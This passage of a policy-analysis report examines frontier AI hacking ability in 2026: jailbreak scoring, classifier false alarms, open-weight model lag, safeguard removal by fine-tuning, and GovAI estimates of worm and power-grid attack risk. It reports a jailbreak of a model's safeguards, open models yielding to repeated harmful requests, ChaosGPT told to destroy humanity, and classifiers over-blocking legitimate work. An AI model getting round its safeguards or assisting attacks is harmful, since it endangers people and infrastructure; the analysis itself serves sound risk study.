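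According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale, but Amazon and the government could check this claim. If it is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost no additional help.

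Anthropic and several partners then proposed a common way to rate such bypasses, or jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The June jailbreak would score low on added ability, while a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would score much higher. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test before the release. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent them completely.

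### False alarms

In response to the June jailbreak, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may also stop legitimate work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

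Most people whom a classifier stops will be honest, because most users are. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch every malicious session but also interrupt 1 per cent of honest ones. They will then interrupt about 100 honest sessions for each malicious one. That may be reasonable when the interruption only means a slightly worse answer from an older model, but it is a greater burden for a security researcher, whose daily work looks like an attack.

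Vetted access probably solves this for employees of established firms, but it works less well for researchers who lack formal evidence of their skill. An independent researcher can get Defense access but can't apply for permission to write exploits, however good she is. Some people who would once have released a worm to show off now earn money by reporting flaws, so it would be a mistake to make that career much harder to enter.

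### Small utilities and poorer countries

When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He argued that defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can check their own systems (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026).

He understates what a small group can do. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a village waterworks outside Glasswing. But someone has to install it, and the partners may never look at the specialised software that runs the pumps. Many small utilities also have more basic problems, such as factory-set passwords, which they could fix without Mythos if they had the staff. Anthropic has since offered $35 million of free use to organisations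 that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This should improve widely used programs, but it won't pay for the staff that small utilities need.

Poorer countries have a stronger complaint. The 200 partners came from more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. The June order also showed that foreign defenders can lose access within hours. When the government began to relax the order, a group of American organisations got Mythos back while Anthropic was still negotiating for its foreign partners. A power company in Kenya or Peru can't safely build its defences around a tool that another country's government may switch off. It can now apply for Defense access like anyone else, but it could still lose that access.

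### Who decides, and what the law requires

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm they reject has to compete with firms they accept. Anthropic publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation.

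Governments could decide instead, but the June order is not an encouraging example. The government acted within days, gave no detailed reasons and cut off honest users everywhere because of a jailbreak that may have been trivial. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. That seems better than a company or a minister deciding alone, though such a body would still have to choose whom to trust.

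The law currently leaves most of these choices to developers. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents. Neither law specifies which customers a developer may accept. The US government can use export controls to keep a model from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order an escalation that may oblige companies to check their users' nationality. People who use a model to break into computers can still be prosecuted under the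 kind of law used to convict Robert Morris.

### How long the head start lasts

Rivals will catch up with any restricted model, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for Glasswing. They caught up soon after Mythos Preview appeared in April. GPT-5.5 had also beaten the AI Security Institute's forecast by May, and Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level by September. The makers of all these models restrict dangerous uses, so it matters more how soon open-weight models reach the same level.

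Anthropic's own figures suggest that Mythos is only moderately ahead of its other models. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 per cent. The models may have read about some of these flaws in training, which would make both scores too high. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Restricting Mythos helps defenders mainly with those flaws, because an attacker with another model is less likely to find them first.

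Even a few months' head start can help defenders a great deal if they use it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with Claude models in 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla can send a fix to most of its users within days. But the owner of an old industrial controller may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install one, or may find that the manufacturer no longer issues updates, so a few months is probably too short.

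## Open-weight models and people who remove the safeguards

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI place on Mythos and Astra. As with stolen weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their requests or cut off their access. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can't delete other people's copies.

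The model's training to refuse harmful requests comes with the weights, but users can train it away. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that further training on a small set of examples can be enough. Some people won't need to do that. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A security consultant told reporters that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the other, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to help them (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

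The largest open models still need specialised hardware, so a hobbyist would probably have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor its customers and turn some away, but those customers can go to another host. Models that fit on a home computer are weaker, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that they match the best models from up to a year earlier.

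### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. It scores models on an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model.

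This measure of the lag is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

Four months is probably too low an estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models out of public tests. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight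 months apart.

Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

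AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made an unusually large improvement on earlier models. It warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by the two institutes, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped without resistance with every kind of attack the institutes tried.

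Open models can be much cheaper, which partly makes up for the lag. One attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model. At advertised prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but Zhuo and colleagues argue that a criminal can afford many failures. An attack is worth trying if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. A thousand V4-Pro attempts would cost $1,190, so one modest ransom would pay for them. These prices are for models run on their developers' own servers, though, where the developer could still close the criminal's account.

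### What six months gives defenders

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 0 and an open model gains it in month 6. Until then, only vetted users have the ability, and they use it to find flaws so that software makers can issue patches. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the users of widely used software install a patch within three months. If the rest continue at the same rate, the share still unprotected *t* months after a patch comes out is

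0.1^(*t*/3).

The table shows what is still unpatched when the open model is released. The figures for the controllers are based on the assumption that owners install updates at a yearly shutdown and that these shutdowns are spread evenly over the year.

| System | Patch comes out | Still vulnerable in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used software | Month 0 | 1 per cent |
| Widely used software | Month 3 | 10 per cent |
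| Widely used software | Month 5 | 46 per cent |
| Controllers updated once a year | Month 0 | About 50 per cent |
| Equipment that no longer gets updates | Never | 100 per cent |

The 1 per cent figure is optimistic, because many of the slowest owners will probably never patch. If it took 100 days for half of users to install a patch, as the data from 2008 to 2014 suggest, 28 per cent would still be vulnerable after six months. EternalBlue worked on about 400 million computers, so even 10 per cent would be 40 million, more than 170 times as many as WannaCry infected.

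For widely used software, restricting the closed model helps a great deal if the makers issue patches in the first few months, but enough unpatched machines remain for a very large worm. For equipment that nobody patches, it delays the danger by six months without reducing it. Owners could use that time to take their controllers off the internet, but they could already have done so. Zhuo and colleagues point out that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained components. Attackers used to ignore many such systems because breaking into each one took too much skilled work, and AI could change that.

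A well-placed defender can do a lot with early access to a powerful model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But attackers can learn from every fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

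That precaution protects users less if software can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. A wave of patches may therefore leave owners who are slow to install them worse off than before. The delay most helps defenders who update quickly, and they were already the safest.

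### ChaosGPT and the authors of worms

In 2023, someone created ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, without needing an open-weight model. The agent ran on GPT-4, so OpenAI could have cut it off at any time. Its creator was probably curious about what would happen, or wanted an audience.

In that respect the creator of ChaosGPT resembles some of the people who wrote early worms. Sven Jaschan apparently wrote Sasser to show what he could do, and Robert Morris wanted to make a point about security. But Jaschan could have destroyed people's files and didn't, whereas ChaosGPT's creator asked for the worst possible outcome and had no means of bringing it about. Most people probably wouldn't have given that instruction if it had any chance of working, but we can't tell whether the creator would have.

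A worm also did only what its author had written. To erase disks, Jaschan would have had to add code, which would have given him time to think about it. An AI agent works out the steps itself, so its user can ask for destruction in one sentence without planning any of it. A capable agent with no safeguards might carry out a joke as if it were a serious order. The early worms are reassuring mainly because the people who wrote them were more often reckless than destructive, but a reckless user of such an agent could cause serious damage without intending to.

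Refusals and monitoring should stop most pranksters. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes some effort, which might also deter them, but only one person has to do it and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

### The case for publishing weights

Users of an open model can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it not to change. AISI lists these benefits alongside the risks, and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that start-ups and research institutions around the world have come to depend on Chinese open models.

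Openness also answers the strongest complaint about restricted release, which is that if all the best models are closed, a few companies and governments decide who may use them. A power company in Kenya that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the US government orders its access cut off.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents broke into, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. A security researcher who runs her own model doesn't need anyone's approval, and no classifier will wrongly flag her work as an attack. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says that open models improve the security of AI, and he may be right even though his company sells chips to the people who run them.

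Another argument is that one more open model adds little to the tools attackers already have, which is often true of a single release. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 by July 2026, so a slightly better model would not have changed much. The extortion figures also support this view so far, with no sudden jump up to September. But small improvements can add up to a large one, even if each looks harmless compared with the one before, so it would be better to compare a new model with what attackers could do a year or two earlier.

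Supporters of openness can also point to the fight over encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, so a student named Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish his program online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code was speech. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* notes that the case never produced a final appellate verdict, and that courts have treated code as speech only in narrow circumstances. Encryption also mainly protects its users, while a model that is good at finding software flaws is about as useful to attackers as to defenders.

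### The case against

A developer that keeps a model closed by mistake can still publish it later, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. This is a good reason to wait and test a model before publishing it, but a weaker reason never to publish it. Waiting also has a downside, because honest users go without the model in the meantime.

The leak of EternalBlue was also irreversible, but Microsoft could make that exploit useless with a single patch. There is no equivalent remedy for a model that can find new flaws, because each patch fixes one flaw and the user can tell the model to look for another.

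People can also use an open model without proving who they are. If amateurs stopped writing worms because defences improved, a strong enough open model could lead some of them to start again.

Zhuo and colleagues accept much of the case against openness but think it is too late to contain AI's hacking ability. They expect attacks by AI agents whatever developers do, since attackers can use open models or train their own. They want defenders to build hacking agents first, keep them inside audited test networks, and use what they find to train other agents that can only defend. This plan would require much better security than the NSA had for its own hacking tools. Still, they make a strong case against relying on safeguards alone.

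### What developers did in 2026

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the model's weights in August. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The formula above suggests that about 30 per cent of users would have installed the patches within those two weeks if all the patches had come out on the first day. A two-week delay is better than none, but it is far shorter than the four to seven months by which open models lag.

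Other Chinese companies weakened their models or withheld the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without its weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach the point where "it's actually possible to do harm".

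Developers can weaken a model by leaving offensive material out of its training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI security company Fangcun AI, considers this a good balance between cost and effectiveness (Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026)). Someone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model, which takes more work than unlocking an ability held back by refusals.

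Zhuo and colleagues doubt that filtering training data does much against hacking. A model that reasons well about code can work out an attack it has never read about, and an agent can look up missing information while it works. Filtering may therefore slow an amateur without stopping a skilled group. A developer also can't easily remove a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to find and repair them, though the Chinese companies' new models are reportedly better at defence.

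DeepSeek has since announced that it may stop publishing the weights of some models. According to a Bulgarian report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company may withhold a model that is at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless an internal analysis finds a margin of safety. The areas are cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Outsiders can't check an internal analysis, and the industry has published few tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited in the same report, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31.

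### What governments proposed

On 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, including AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on use abroad. The draft was not yet in force in mid-November. The government had been ambivalent about openness for some time. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called for open source in a July speech and then, in his next point, for AI to remain secure and controllable.

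In June President Trump signed an order that lets American developers submit their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Submission is voluntary, but OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). In August officials told companies that the tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had wanted mandatory reviews of both kinds of model. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

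The exemption covers the models that most need testing before release. A developer can still switch off a closed model if testing comes too late, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it can't recall published weights. However, the United States can't make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing it, and CAISI can download the weights afterwards like anyone else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at certain points in the supply chain.

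In November a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy, often without anyone keeping track. The report compared this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through rural phone networks, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. It recommended that the United States build its own alternative, find out which models its organisations run, and share information about threats. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also calls for the country to develop safer open models. Such models might win honest users away from Chinese ones, but a malicious user would choose whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards.

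## Two attempts to put numbers on the risk

The value of a few months' delay depends on how likely a catastrophic attack is and how much damage it would do. The Centre for the Governance of AI published two studies in 2026 that try to estimate this risk, one for data-damaging worms and one for a blackout across much of the United States. The worm estimate depends heavily on how many people might attempt an attack, while the grid estimate depends more on how many things one attacker would have to do at once.

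### Five classes of attacker

Halstead and Righetti sort hackers by the most they could put into a single operation, using RAND's definitions.

| Class | Most it can put into one operation | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Amateur hackers | About 1 million |
| Lone professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
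| Organised groups | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists | 100–1,000 |
| Second-tier states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| Top-tier states | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The numbers in the last column are guesses by the study's survey respondents. Each state counts as one actor, however many hacking units it has. For simplicity, Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally able.

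### The formula

For each class they estimate two probabilities over a year. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member could make a data-damaging worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release such a worm if able to. The chance that the class attacks is then

*p* = capability × willingness.

To combine the five classes, they use

P(attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*).

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the five values of 1 − *p* together, which gives the chance that no class attacks. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Adding the five values of *p* would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it.

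The expected damage is P(attack) multiplied by the damage a worm would do. For example, a 5 per cent annual chance of a $10 billion worm has an expected cost of $500 million a year. The calculation counts only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might lead people to improve their security or inspire copycats, and both effects are hard to model.

### Who would release a worm if they could?

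The table shows median estimates of willingness, as percentages. The experts work on cybersecurity and AI's effects on it. The forecasters are "superforecasters", people who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99 | 90 | 99 |
| Lone professionals | 85 | 85 | 99 |
| Organised groups | 4 | 60 | 90 |
| Second-tier states | 4 | 57 | 18 |
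| Top-tier states | 3 | 35 | 5 |

The 99 per cent for hobbyists is the chance that at least one of them is willing to wipe other people's computers, and it can be that high even if very few are. If one in 100,000 were willing, we would expect ten willing people among a million hobbyists, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. One in 217,000 would be enough to give 99 per cent. There are only about five top-tier states, so a similar figure for them would mean that most of them were willing.

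History supports a high figure for hobbyists, but not quite as high as 99 per cent. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine destructively motivated worms by individuals from 1998 to 2005, or one every 0.7 to 1.5 years. If such worms arrive at random, the chance of at least one in a given year is between 49 and 76 per cent. The gap between that range and 99 per cent comes from the argument about numbers. Most of those worms did not damage people's data, so they are weaker evidence about worms that do.

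A different comparison gives a much lower figure. Humpal's count of extremist attacks and plots against American infrastructure implies about one case a year for every 14 million adults able to carry one out. If hobbyist hackers were no more destructive than those adults, the chance that at least one of a million hackers would be willing would be about 7 per cent. They are probably more willing, because releasing a worm from a bedroom takes less nerve than attacking a substation. But nobody has measured how willing they are, and Halstead and Righetti's "high confidence" in their figure seems too strong.

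The estimates for the other classes rest on very few cases. NotPetya is the only destructive worm by a top-tier state in 26 years, which gives about 4 per cent a year. As a check, Halstead and Righetti multiply the annual chance of war between top-tier states (0.4 to 4 per cent, according to forecasting platforms) by a guessed 20 to 50 per cent chance that a state at war would use a worm, which gives 0.1 to 2 per cent a year. They have no precedent for organised groups, since criminals have held back and terrorists have never launched a major worm.

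The forecasters' figure for organised groups was 90 per cent, more than twenty times the authors' figure. The gap could reflect different views of terrorists, or it could arise because there may be a thousand such groups and only one needs to be willing.

### Who could make one?

Halstead and Righetti split capability into building an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work once someone has the exploit. These are their own medians, in per cent:

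| Class | Build an elite exploit | Do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0 | 1 |
| Lone professionals | 0.1 | 8 |
| Organised groups | 6 | 33 |
| Second-tier states | 33 | 100 |
| Top-tier states | 95 | 100 |

The near-zero figures for individuals rest mainly on cost. An elite exploit probably takes $100,000 to $1 million to develop, mostly in skilled labour, and a hobbyist has about $1,000. Brokers who supply governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for one. If thousands of amateurs could make them, that price would collapse. The work has also become harder since 2017. EternalBlue was a single exploit, but an attacker today would probably have to chain three or four exploits to do the same thing.

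Putting the authors' medians into the formula gives about 2.9 per cent a year for top-tier states, 1.3 per cent for second-tier states and less than 0.1 per cent for each of the other classes. Together that is a 4 per cent chance of a major data-damaging worm. The same calculation gives 26 per cent with the forecasters' medians and 38 per cent with the experts'. (Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the whole range of each estimate, so these are only rough versions of their results.)

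The years since NotPetya provide a simple test of these figures. No such worm struck from 2018 to 2025. If the yearly chance had been 4 per cent, the probability of eight years without one would have been about 71 per cent. At 26 per cent a year it would have been 9 per cent, and at 38 per cent only 2 per cent. The respondents were looking ahead and may have thought the danger was growing. Still, the experts' figures are hard to reconcile with the record, mainly because they thought it so likely that some state would be willing.

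### What the formula does with a million hobbyists

Hobbyists add nothing to today's risk in this model because their capability is zero. AI could give them some capability, and the risk they add would then depend on what "capability" means. The table uses the earlier example, where we expect ten of a million hobbyists to be willing, and assumes that willing hobbyists are as likely as others to have the skill.

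| Share of hobbyists who are able | Expected number able and willing | Chance of at least one | Capability × willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 2.5 | 92 per cent | 25 per cent |

The last two columns differ because Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class has the same ability. In their formula, a capability of 10 per cent means a one-in-ten chance that every hobbyist is capable and a nine-in-ten chance that none is. This assumption is reasonable if we are unsure whether a new AI tool works at all. If the tool works for some people and not for others, the formula understates the risk, in this example by a factor of up to ten.

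This matters because, in the study's main scenario, AI enables only a quarter of lone professionals to build elite exploits. A willingness of 85 per cent implies about two willing people in that class on average. If each has a one-in-four chance of being able to build an exploit, the chance that at least one of them can is 38 per cent, while the formula gives 21 per cent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

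Skill and willingness may not be independent, however. The most skilled hackers can earn money by reporting flaws, so they may be the least willing. That would bring the true figure down again.

### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700. Thirteen forecasters and eight experts replied to the first wave, in July and August 2025. Thirteen forecasters and four experts replied to the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, when people could revise their views after Anthropic's report on the spying operation run through Claude.

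The experts' column in the willingness table therefore represents four people. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so one changed answer could move it a long way. Across both groups, estimates for every class ranged from near zero to more than 60 per cent. The experts were also people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

Respondents first estimated the risk assuming no improvement in AI. They then supposed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI enabled 25 per cent of lone professionals to find flaws and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They also assumed that the model was open-weight and had no safeguards.

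The median expert's estimate of the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, from about 12 per cent to 41 per cent, and the median forecaster's tripled, from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent. The starting figures are plausible, since there was one such worm between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 6 per cent a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model implies that this increase would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

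They take the increase as a sign that respondents see elite exploits as the main obstacle. But every respondent had read a 16-page version of the study, which made that argument. That version left out the authors' probabilities to avoid influencing the answers, but its argument could have influenced them too.

### The chance of a trillion-dollar worm

The experts and forecasters also estimated the total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026. With the uplift, the median expert's expected damage rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median forecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009, so even the estimates without the uplift are at least ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti call them implausible and give them less weight.

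Very small probabilities explain part of the excess. Both groups gave roughly a one-in-1,000 chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If the damage came to $3 trillion, that possibility alone would add $3 billion to the expected damage, nearly a third of the forecasters' total. Few people can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but the difference changes the expected damage for the year by $2.7 billion.

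The damage figures have a similar problem. The paper argues for a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today, but uses $1 billion to $150 billion when it runs the model on the survey answers. The geometric mean is about $39 billion for the first range and about $12 billion for the second. The choice of range could therefore change the result threefold, as much as the forecasters thought AI would.

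### Would the AI write the rest of the worm?

The largest uncertainty in the uplift scenario may be the work that remains once someone has an exploit. A lone professional has only an estimated 8 per cent chance of completing that work. If AI helps only with exploits, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or a 1.7 per cent chance of an attack by this class of attacker. If the worm does $10 billion of damage, the expected cost is $170 million a year. If AI can also do the remaining work, the chance rises to 21 per cent and the expected cost to $2.1 billion a year.

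The experts' median for the same work was zero. Taken literally, this means an AI that only wrote exploits would create no new risk from lone professionals. Halstead and Righetti think a model good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at the rest of the work, since both depend on general programming skill. That seems likely, and current models already write large programs. If so, the difficulty behind the low capability figures for individuals would disappear at about the same time as the difficulty of writing exploits.

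### Safeguards and a four-month head start

The first wave of the survey also compared three ways of releasing a model with this ability. In the baseline, the developer publishes the weights with no safeguards. In the first alternative, it keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse, and defends it against jailbreaks. In the second, the public gets that restricted version for four months while selected defenders use an unrestricted one, and then the developer publishes the weights. The defenders are Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted bug hunters.

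The median expert and the median forecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They thought refusals would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, because better-equipped groups could get round them. Many worried that a skilled group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service, which would give amateurs access to the ability despite the refusals.

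Several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to check and may not know which flaws to fix first. Others thought that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit. These doubts also apply today, because open models have trailed closed ones at hacking by a similar length of time.

The survey asked about safeguards in general, before anyone had seen how Anthropic and OpenAI would restrict their strongest models. It assumed security that would stop an individual hacker, but not a state, from stealing the weights. Identity checks and better protection of the weights might reduce the risk more than respondents expected. One reason to doubt this is that people got into Mythos Preview on its first day.

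### Forecasts made before Mythos

Respondents also predicted when AI would reach the level in the scenario. Halstead and Righetti give the experts' median as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the forecasters' as 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late. On one set of Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181.

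Mythos Preview also built an attack that took complete control of machines running the operating system FreeBSD without any action by their users. The attack didn't count as an elite exploit only because too few machines run FreeBSD. Anthropic's experts got these results with a very large computing budget, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled people working for three months. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet their test.

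Mythos therefore makes the scenario likely to arrive sooner, but it doesn't show that respondents were wrong about what would follow. It also gives defenders new tools, a benefit the formula leaves out. If software makers use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them, risk would rise less than the formula implies, especially after the first few months.

The model also leaves out some routes to a destructive worm. An attacker could combine several weaker exploits, infect the computers of people who visit a popular website, or release a worm that uses AI to rewrite its own code as it spreads. These attacks might become possible before elite exploits do. The study counts only economic losses, so it leaves out patients who die because a hospital's computers are down. Some of the omissions make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and they may not cancel out.

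The worm study is most useful for comparing assumptions. It gives good reason to think that widely available elite exploits would raise expected damage by billions of dollars a year if the same tools also helped people finish the worm, but much less reason to prefer any one figure between $1 billion and $10 billion.

### A $100 billion blackout

The other study, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, starts with $100 billion in damage and estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause it. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

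A rough calculation supports this. A blackout that left 100 million people without power for a week would total 16.8 billion person-hours without electricity. Sandworm's 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 1.4 million, so the hypothetical blackout would be about 12,000 times as large. It would also affect twice as many people as the accidental blackout of August 2003.

GovAI considers two ways to attack a power grid. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading blackout and then stop engineers from restoring power. Neither depends on one difficult step the way a worm depends on an elite exploit. The main limit is how well attackers can organise many different skills across dozens or even hundreds of targets.

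If each intrusion has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered in time for defenders to stop the whole operation, an attacker with ten targets has a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden. With a hundred targets, that chance falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Adding spare targets in case some attacks fail makes discovery more likely. A worm's author has less of this problem, because the worm spreads by itself and usually finishes before defenders can react.

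The same calculation shows how AI might help an attacker. If better tools cut the chance of discovery to 1 per cent for each intrusion, an attacker with a hundred targets would have a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden at all of them. He would still have to understand each site's equipment well enough to keep the power off.

### The Lloyd's scenario

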